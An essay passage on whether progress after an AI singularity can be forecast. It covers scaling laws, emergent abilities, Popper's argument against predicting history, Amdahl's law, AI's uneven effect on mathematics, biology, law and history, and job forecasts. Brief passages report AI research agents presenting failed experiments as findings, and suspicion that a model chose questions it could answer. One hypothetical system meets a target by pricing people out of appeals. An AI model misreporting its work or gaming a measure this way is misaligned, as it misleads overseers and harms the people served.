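Scaling laws are fitted curves that apply to new generations of models. For systems that learn in use, mathematicians have a proof. Suppose a hospital's program has *N* rules for estimating each patient's chance of complications (*N* is no longer the number of parameters). The program's estimate is a weighted average of the rules' estimates, and every rule starts with the same weight. When the program learns what happened to a patient, it reduces each rule's weight according to how wrong that rule was.

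The program's *regret* is its total error minus the total error of whichever single rule turns out to have been best. If the error for each patient is a Brier score, which lies between 0 and 1, and the program reduces the weights at a suitable rate, its regret after *T* patients is at most

√((*T*/2) ln *N*).

Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi give the proof in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006). With 1,000 rules and 10,000 patients, the limit is about 186, or 0.019 per patient. With a million patients, the limit rises to about 1,860 but falls to 0.0019 per patient.

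The proof doesn't require future patients to resemble past ones. The limit would hold even if they arrived during an epidemic, or if an enemy picked them to make the program perform badly. It would also hold after a singularity, though there is no such guarantee for a fitted curve.

But the program is guaranteed only to do almost as well as the best of its rules, and after a singularity all of them might be bad. If the best rule had an average Brier score of 0.25, no better than answering 0.5 every time, the program would be guaranteed only a score of about 0.27 or better over the first 10,000 patients.

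### What an average leaves out

Both results concern average error, and an average can hide the changes people most want to foresee. Suppose one token in a million comes at a point in a mathematical proof where only real understanding would help. If a new model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, its average loss falls by about 0.0000045. That change would be too small to see on a scaling curve, even though it might be what makes the model able to do mathematics.

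The regret limit has the same weakness. It allows a total regret of 186 over 10,000 patients, which could be a slightly worse estimate for everybody or 186 completely wrong estimates, all for the first patients with a new disease.

Neither formula contains a term for what a system discovers or what people do with the discovery. A chemist who knew the loss of next year's model to three decimal places would not know which compounds it would propose, or whether any of them would work.

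### How smooth progress produces sudden results

Many useful tasks have a long series of steps that must all go right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, a system that gets each one right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task only 0.6 per cent of the time, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. A slight improvement in a system that was already good at each step can therefore take it from almost never completing the task to completing it reliably.

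A forecaster who measured the success rate per step could have predicted this jump, so sudden results aren't necessarily unpredictable. But the measurement has to be very accurate. If the forecaster knows only that the rate is between 98.5 and 99.5 per cent, the forecast for the whole task ranges from 22 to 61 per cent.

The forecaster also has to know how well the system corrects its own mistakes. If it detects and corrects nine in ten of them, a success rate of 95 per cent per step rises to 99.5 per cent, and the system completes 61 per cent of the tasks instead of 0.6 per cent. A small improvement in checking could therefore matter more than years of improvement in the steps themselves.

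Researchers have argued about such jumps since Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Wei's team collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did well. They called these abilities *emergent* and argued that nobody could predict them just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. An addition problem that earns credit only when every digit is right works like a shorter version of the 100-step task. When they gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues doubted that scoring explains every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*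 (2024), they found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring.

Partial credit is useful to a developer who wants early warning of an ability. It's less useful to people who will live with the results, because in practice a nearly correct result often counts as a failure. One false step invalidates a proof, and a drug that is safe in nearly every respect may still kill people.

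Two papers from 2025 reached different conclusions about whether performance on particular tasks can be predicted from scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues trained their own models with a fixed ratio of text to parameters and found that a simple formula described the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular tests.

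The logarithm is a sensible choice. In the 100-step task, the logarithm of the overall success rate is 100 times the logarithm of the success rate per step, so it changes as smoothly as the per-step rate does. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since Krajewski and colleagues held constant much of what varied in the results that Lourie and colleagues collected. A developer can do the same within one series of models. After a singularity, AI systems would be redesigning the training methods, so it might be possible to hold very little constant.

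### A steady index and a sudden score

The same contrast appears in the results for 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic, combines scores from many standard tests (benchmarks) on a single scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, close to what extending the trend would have predicted.

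ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5 per cent, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Its page *Claude Opus 5* reports 30.2 per cent for that model in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent for Astra in September. A straight line through the March and July scores would have predicted roughly 40 per cent for September.

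The two records are compatible. Epoch AI's method gives each model a capability *c*, and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a steepness *s*. The model's expected score on that benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*))).

When *c* is far below *d*, the score stays close to zero even as *c* rises. It climbs quickly when *c* is near *d*, then levels off just below 100 per cent. At 14 or 15 points a year, the index rises by about seven points in six months. If ARC-AGI-3 followed this formula, its steepness would have to be about 0.8 for the score to rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent over those seven points. At that steepness, the score would go from 1 to 99 per cent in nine or ten months. In March, when every score was near zero, forecasters had almost no information about the test's difficulty or steepness, so even an exact forecast of the index would not have told them when the jump would come.

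They could also have been wrong about the harness, the program that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the information available to the model as it works, so a forecast of the model's capability alone could not have predicted both scores.

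If the trend continues, the index will reach about 181 or 182 by September 2027. That forecast is precise and easy to check, but a biologist can't learn from it what a system scoring 181 can do that one scoring 167 can't.

### Which curve to extend

Forecasters who agree on the data may still disagree about the shape of the curve. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but argues that newer technologies keep taking over from older ones, so overall progress stays exponential. Modis thinks Kurzweil may be looking at the middle of one large S-curve.

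Early data makes it hard to tell exponential growth from growth that levels off. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 and grows almost as fast at first, but has a ceiling of 100. After three years they are at 8 and about 7.5. After ten years they are at 1,024 and about 91.

People on both sides have made bad forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling of coal output, predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, though he called the figure notional. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at around 92 per cent and still rising. They object that treating either S-curves or exponentials as a law of nature assumes what needs to be explained.

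### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper had an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on the curve. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he set out to refute the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course, as Karl Marx had thought. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the argument's five steps:

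1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. People cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, the future growth of their scientific knowledge.
3. So they cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the basic aim of people who look for laws of history is mistaken.

Few people would dispute the first premise, given the effects of antibiotics alone. It would probably be even more true after a singularity, because discoveries would come faster and more events would depend on them.

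The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise. Popper found this premise convincing in itself, since we "cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a post on the blog Naimisha Forest, illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery.

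Popper conceded that this was no proof, but said he had a separate, formal one that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", could predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published it much later in *The Open Universe*. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book in the *London Review of Books*, thought it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. That claim is much weaker than it may seem, because it doesn't rule out calibrated forecasts that give an event a probability of, say, 80 per cent.

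McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food. Marx had the further difficulty that capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and fix some of them, so his forecast became part of the new knowledge that undermined it.

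Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. He also allowed predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought most scientific predictions were of this conditional kind. Astronomers can predict an eclipse outright because they combine a conditional prediction with the knowledge that its conditions hold. They can do so far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while human society is neither.

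On this view, a scaling law is a legitimate scientific prediction. It gives the approximate loss if a developer trains a model of a given size on a given amount of text by a given method. Whether anyone will build that model depends on money, politics and chips. The rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index is what Popper called a trend, and he warned that a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

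Popper's second premise is weaker than it looks, because the "growth" of knowledge can mean either its content or its rate. He is right about content, since anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. But we can forecast the rate without knowing the content, just as a librarian can expect about a thousand new books next year without knowing what they will say. Even the content may be partly foreseeable. People can have the general idea of a future invention, such as television, before anyone knows how to make it, according to a reply to Popper on Mises Wire, an economics site.

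Still, the effects of a discovery often depend on exactly what it is. In the 1970s, a surgeon who operated on stomach ulcers might have correctly predicted that medicine would soon treat them better. But the better treatments were pills, first drugs that reduced stomach acid and then antibiotics, after Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Operations for ulcers became much rarer, which the surgeon could not have foreseen from even a perfect forecast of the rate of medical progress.

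### Predicting at a coarser scale

If forecasters cannot predict the details of future knowledge, they might do better predicting its broad features. Some theoretical work supports this, though less strongly than people tend to think.

Yampolskiy mentions two results from computer science that seem to count against predicting what programs will do. Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular way, though people can still prove things about individual programs. The other is *computational irreducibility*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for when there is no shortcut to working out a system's exact future, as in some cellular automata.

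In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse versions of automata made of a single row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

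Their method groups the cells into blocks and replaces each block with a single coarse cell. They then look for a simpler rule that governs the coarse cells directly. The simpler rule works only if running the original system and then converting the result to coarse cells always gives the same answer as converting the starting row to coarse cells and then running the simpler rule.

One success was Wolfram's rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. They took blocks of three cells and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A run of 1s therefore loses one coarse cell from each end at every step. Without running a simulation, we can calculate that a run of 101 coarse cells will vanish at the 51st step, which is the 153rd step of the original system. But this forecast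 leaves out everything narrower than three cells, where rule 146's complicated behaviour occurs.

Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 rules in some way. They did not know whether they had failed with the other 16 for lack of computing power or for a deeper reason. No one had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. To their knowledge, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 with such a proof, and the predictable coarse version they found for it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so they counted a block of five cells as 1 if it had that pattern and as 0 otherwise. The resulting forecast, that every coarse cell will be 0 after the first step, is always correct but gives almost no information.

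So a system can be predictable in some respect even if there is no shortcut to predicting its details, but that respect may not be one anyone cares about. Unlike the cells in a cellular automaton, which always follow one fixed rule, researchers change their methods, and after a singularity the methods might change faster than anyone could find a coarse description of them.

*Prediction* (2010) gives a useful example from physics, the air in an office, which contains roughly 10²⁵ molecules. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule beyond its first few collisions, yet a cheap thermometer gives a steady reading. The temperature is an average over so many molecules that their individual variations cancel out, and no single molecule can change it noticeably.

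Discoveries don't always cancel out like this, because a few matter far more than the rest. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 results in some field every year, and most are worth one unit each to the people who use them. In one year out of ten, a single result is worth 10,000 units. The field's output is worth about 1,000 units in nine of the years and about 11,000 in the other. A forecaster who correctly predicted the number of results every year could still be wrong about their value by a factor of eleven in the year of the great discovery.

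## Would every field of knowledge be affected in the same way?

A thousand new results a year would affect each field differently. In mathematics, a computer might check many of them within days. In cancer medicine, each promising treatment would need its own trial, and hospitals could not find enough patients for a thousand trials. In philosophy, the new results might only lead to more disagreement.

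Much of the difference comes from how much time and money it takes to check a result. Where checking is quick and inexpensive, people can get good work out of a system that is usually wrong. Suppose that one in a hundred of a system's ideas is sound. If the ideas are proofs and a program can check each one in a minute, it will find the sound one in under two hours. If they are drugs and each trial costs $20 million, finding the one that works could cost $2 billion.

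Fields also get their data in different ways. A program that proves theorems can generate as many examples as its hardware allows. Biologists have to grow living things to get data, and historians can't recover a document once every copy is destroyed. Most work in algebra doesn't require waiting for experiments, whereas some studies of ageing take decades. Some fields also lack an agreed idea of progress, so nobody could check whether a forecast of it was right. These properties don't always occur together. For example, law has millions of recorded decisions to learn from, but no experiment can show whether a decision was just.

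### The part that AI does not speed up

Suppose that AI makes a share *s* of the work on a research project *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone. A project that used to take a year now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* years, so the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if much of it has to run one step at a time. The formula gives these speed-ups:

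| Share of the time that AI speeds up (*s*) | *k* = 10 | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

With *k* at 1,000, the three projects go about 2, 10 and 91 times faster. A forecaster who thinks *k* is 1,000 when it is really a million makes almost no error in the top two rows, but one who thinks *s* is 0.9 when it is really 0.99 is wrong by a factor of nine. Once AI is very fast, a forecast of research depends mostly on the part of the work AI does not speed up.

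This helps forecasters, because a laboratory can time its own work today, and the ceiling of 1/(1 − *s*) holds however capable AI systems become, as long as the project keeps its present form. Suppose half of a medical project's time is spent waiting for patients' results, and AI does the other half 1,000 times faster. The project then goes about twice as fast. If an AI system finds a blood test that gives the same information in a tenth of the time, the project goes about 20 times as fast as it did originally. A forecaster could have calculated the old ceiling exactly and still missed this change because, as Popper argued, nobody can fully describe a discovery before someone makes it.

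### Mathematics

Mathematics probably has a smaller slow part than any other field considered here, and AI has recently made rapid progress in it. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest section, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 with 50 problems in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's corrections, published in June, dealt with errors in about two-fifths of all FrontierMath problems, so even automatic checking depends on someone having supplied the right answer.

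Once a model can pass every exam, it can be tested only on problems that nobody has solved. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation that posed roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

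Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42 per cent. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 have a Lean version and 216, or 58 per cent, depend on the written argument alone. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative put the share published without full verification slightly lower, at about half.

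OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a wrong sign. The mistake invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 papers make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but the true error rate is surely higher, since few people could have read most of the papers by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the ones without a Lean check.

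Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that both correspond to what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen, of Cambridge, found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs.

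How much AI speeds up mathematics also depends on when the work counts as finished. OpenAI reported that its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. That is less than five days for a verified theorem, but two months later mathematicians were still trying to understand why the theorem is true. Some of the October manuscripts may take even longer to understand. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have thrown it away.

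The October release is better evidence for forecasters than a selection of successes would be, because OpenAI gave the approximate number of attempts. Its earlier announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented ten results that the company had picked, from which readers can't infer a success rate. The October release did not list the problems the model had failed to solve, though Sutherland thinks it should. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model thought of some of the questions itself. If so, it may have favoured questions it could answer, and 9 per cent would be a poor guide to how it would do on questions that people care about.

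### Laboratory biology

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean that can check an experiment before someone carries it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, such as growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. About half could use the internet but no AI tools. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

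The trial's main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), which was not a significant difference. Of the people with models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, though chance could explain the gap. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

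The models had done very well on written biology tests, in some cases better than experts. In the laboratory, they often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

In a companion study, experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of people would complete the core tasks without language models and 27 per cent with them. Both figures were much too high. Their prediction that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25 is harder to judge, because the trial's interval for that ratio on the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers made the opposite mistake about growing cells, which beginners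 found easier than expected.

The trial used mid-2025 models, and one of the best, GPT-5, became available only in August, when the trial was well under way. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA, which would remove one obstacle. They would not by themselves improve anyone's manual skill, and many human cell lines take about a day to divide however good the advice is. Trained biologists might also gain more than beginners because they can spot a bad answer. The trial therefore can't provide a value of *s* for biology in 2026, let alone after a singularity. It does show that forecasters should not estimate *s* from a written test.

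### AI research

AI research seems well suited to automation because its experiments run on computers and a program can score many of its results, such as the speed of training code. But researchers also have to decide which question to ask, what evidence would answer it and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this less measurable part of the work.

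Researchers gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model the research questions behind two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days on each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credit for experiments. They could not find the answers online because the papers were not public. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

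The agents completed essentially all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents began with sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

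The agents were better at criticising their papers than at acting on the criticism. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI systems can already recognise good research, developers could use their judgements as a reward in training, and this gap might close quickly. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdict on these two papers.

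Before the experiment, twelve of the researchers' collaborators predicted the results. Their median probability of at least a "weak accept" was 30 per cent, so the rejections did not surprise most of them. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on ones they couldn't fix. Even people who study AI agents misjudged which part of their own field would be hard for the agents.

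Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways, so it is less likely that one model or its software caused the failures, though newer models may do better.

The study doesn't show how much AI companies depend on this kind of research. If choosing questions and judging evidence takes a tenth of the time and AI can't help with it, AI progress can go at most ten times faster. If companies advance mostly by raising scores that a program can measure, the maximum speedup may be much higher. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is compatible with either possibility.

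### Law

Some legal scholars expect law to have its own singularity, after which it would be more predictable. Benjamin Alarie, a Canadian law professor, proposed the idea in *The Path of the Law: Toward Legal Singularity* (2016). People often go to court because they can't tell how a judge will apply the law to their situation. A program trained on past decisions can estimate that, and Alarie expected more data and better methods to make the estimates nearly certain. People would then settle their disputes or avoid them. They might still argue about what happened, but once they established the facts, the legal consequences would be clear.

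A modest version of this already exists. Alarie co-founded Blue J, a company whose software predicts how courts would decide tax questions, such as whether someone is an employee or an independent contractor. The method works because courts have decided many such cases on similar facts. In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), he and Abdi Aidid argue more broadly that AI could make law "radically better".

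Critics doubt that the method works for all of law, and some would not want it to. Frank Pasquale, in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), wrote that automation may help where both the law and the facts are clear, but warned that it can leave out human values and deliberation. Jennifer Cobbe, in *Legal Singularity and the Reflexivity of Law* (2020), stressed that law has to keep adapting to the society it governs. Robert Weber, in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* (2021), accepted that a perfectly predictable system would be more efficient in a narrow sense, but argued that it would undermine the rule of law.

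American school segregation illustrates Cobbe's concern. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held in *Plessy v. Ferguson* that states could segregate people by race if the facilities were equal. A program trained on the next half-century of decisions would probably have predicted that the court would uphold segregated schools. The court ruled them unlawful in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Lawyers had spent years persuading judges that the old rule was wrong, and a high probability of losing was no reason to stop.

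Better prediction would also change the evidence that predictions are based on. If everyone settled the cases that a program could easily predict, only those it predicted worst would reach court. People would also arrange their affairs to stay just within the predicted legal limits, as taxpayers do now, until legislators changed those limits. Uncertainty might therefore shift to new questions rather than disappear.

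If judges adopted the program's predictions as their decisions, the predictions would always be right, because the program would in effect be deciding the cases. This would give Alarie the certainty he expected without answering Weber's objection. The future of law therefore depends on how much authority people choose to give the program, which better machine learning can't settle.

### Philosophy and history

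Philosophers disagree about what counts as progress in philosophy. Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), measured it by convergence on true answers and concluded that philosophers had converged much less on their big questions than scientists had on theirs. Others also count clearer questions, or arguments that rule out a bad answer, as progress. An AI system might make a lot of progress by one of these standards and none by another.

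Convergence is the easiest of these measures to track, since anyone can survey philosophers every ten years. Suppose the share who accept one theory of free will rose from 60 to 95 per cent after a superintelligence published an argument for it. The argument might be right, or it might only be persuasive, and philosophers would have to check it using the same judgement it had changed. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can test a proof regardless of who finds it convincing, but philosophy has such a test only for an argument's logic, not for its premises.

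In history, some results are easy to check. In 2024, three students won a prize for reading passages from a scroll that Vesuvius had carbonised in AD 79. They used machine learning to detect ink in scans of the scroll, and experts could compare several teams' readings of the same letters. It seems safe to predict that better systems would read more damaged texts and search archives that no historian has time to read.

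But historians also want to know why things happened. They can't rerun 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo to see whether a war still breaks out. A superintelligence could build a detailed simulation, but the surviving evidence would fit many simulations, and war might break out in some but not in others. Historians would also keep asking new questions about the same events as their societies changed. It is therefore much safer to predict how many documents AI will read than to predict that historians will agree about what the documents mean.

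### Goals that people can state and measure

Vinge suggested that people might attain any goal they can state and objectively measure. Applied to all these fields, this rule would distinguish between individual research goals rather than between whole fields. In history, for example, it would cover reading a burnt scroll but not explaining the First World War.

Michael Nielsen's counterexamples show that a goal can be clear and still impossible. Besides signals faster than light, he listed some from mathematics and computing, the subjects where success is easiest to measure. One is a method for classifying topological spaces, shapes that count as the same if one can be stretched into another without tearing. No algorithm can do this in general, however intelligent its designer. Another is Succinct Circuit Value, which asks for the output of a huge circuit from a short description of it. A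 computer can solve it in principle, but the time required grows exponentially with the length of the description. If every extra symbol doubled the time, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more symbols in the same time.

With these exceptions, Vinge's rule means only that people could attain any measurable goal that isn't impossible. That is useful only to someone who knows what is impossible, and experts have sometimes treated an assumption as a limit. Computer scientists had long believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which certain problems can't have fast algorithms. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof, according to Hindustan Times, and experts have begun working out its implications. If it holds up, some tasks in computational biology and database management may be easier than assumed, so a surprise in one field could upset forecasts in several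 others. Nielsen's examples from computing are safer because they rest on proofs.

Goals that are possible separately may be impossible to achieve together. Two companies may each want more than half of the same market, and both can measure their share exactly, but at most one can succeed. The rule also doesn't specify when a goal will be reached. Showing that a treatment keeps people healthy for 30 years may take 30 years, unless people accept indirect evidence.

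Reaching a measured goal is also different from getting what the measure stood for. A government that wanted better courts might ask an AI system to halve the number of appeals. The system could do it by helping judges make fewer mistakes, or by making appeals too expensive for most people. Vinge's rule would correctly predict the number of appeals in either case.

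## How well have AI's effects on professions been forecast?

Jobs are easier to count than good court decisions, so people can check forecasts about professions. The record of these forecasts covers only AI systems well short of superintelligence. It is still relevant to the world after a singularity, because forecasters would have to reason through the same steps with fewer similar cases to learn from.

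### From capability to employment

A forecast of employment in a profession has to get six things right: capability, tasks, adoption, price, demand and employment itself. For translation, the forecaster needs to know how well AI systems will translate and how much of a translator's work they can do. The forecaster also has to predict adoption, because a publisher may own the software and still send every novel to a human translator. If publishers do use it, translations cost less to produce, but the price customers pay depends on competition. Customers then decide how much more translation to buy at the new price. The forecaster can work out how many translators will have jobs only after estimating all of this.

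Someone with perfect knowledge of the technology could still go wrong on the last three links. Suppose that AI doubles output per worker and the price falls in proportion, to half of what it was. Economists measure how strongly customers respond by the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies the quantity sold by 2ᵉ. Each worker produces twice as much as before, so employment changes by a factor of

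2ᵉ / 2 = 2^(*e* − 1).

Both the size and the direction of the change in employment depend on *e*. With *e* at 0.5, the factor is 0.71, and 29 per cent of the jobs disappear. At 1, employment stays the same. At 1.5, the factor is 1.41, and the profession grows by 41 per cent.

The price may also fall by less than this. If wages are only half of a firm's costs, doubling output per worker cuts the cost of each unit by a quarter. Even with *e* at 1.5, customers would buy only 54 per cent more, and employment would fall by 23 per cent. Employment would rise only if *e* were above about 2.4.

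*e* can also change over time, as the economist James Bessen's history of American cotton weaving shows. During the nineteenth century, machines took over nearly all the labour that went into a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew, because cloth had been so expensive that people bought far more of it as the price fell. Later, when most people had enough clothes, further price cuts sold little extra cloth and the industry shed workers. A forecaster who extended the nineteenth-century trend would have wrongly predicted that weaving jobs would keep growing in the twentieth century.

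Errors also accumulate along the chain. If a forecaster has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right about each of the six links, the chance of being right about all six is 26 per cent. Two errors can cancel out, though, so a correct employment forecast doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning (machine learning that uses many-layered networks) would do better than radiologists within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

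Radiology has not shrunk as a profession. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Steve Lohr of the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

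His forecast of capability was much better than his advice. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted the scans by risk so that most needed only one reader. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, and they found 29 per cent more cancers than radiologists working without the software.

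However, mammograms are only one kind of scan, and reading scans is only one part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. By the bottleneck formula, if AI took over all of that work and nothing else, each radiologist could do about 1.6 times as much. Demand might rise enough to absorb the whole increase. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could read scans faster, and doctors ordered more of them. Hospitals also generally need a licensed doctor to take responsibility for the report, however accurate the software is.

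Hinton inferred AI's effect on employment almost directly from its capability. The figures don't rule out an effect, since the shortage of radiologists might have been worse without AI, and he may yet be right about the direction. But his advice was about training, so the timing mattered too. A student who started medical school in 2016 would have qualified at about the time Hinton's ten years ran out, and would have had little trouble finding work.

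### What the 47 per cent meant

The best-known estimate for the whole labour market is three years older. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford scored 702 American occupations from 0 to 1 on how likely it was that computers could do them. About 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations that scored above 0.7, which they called high risk.

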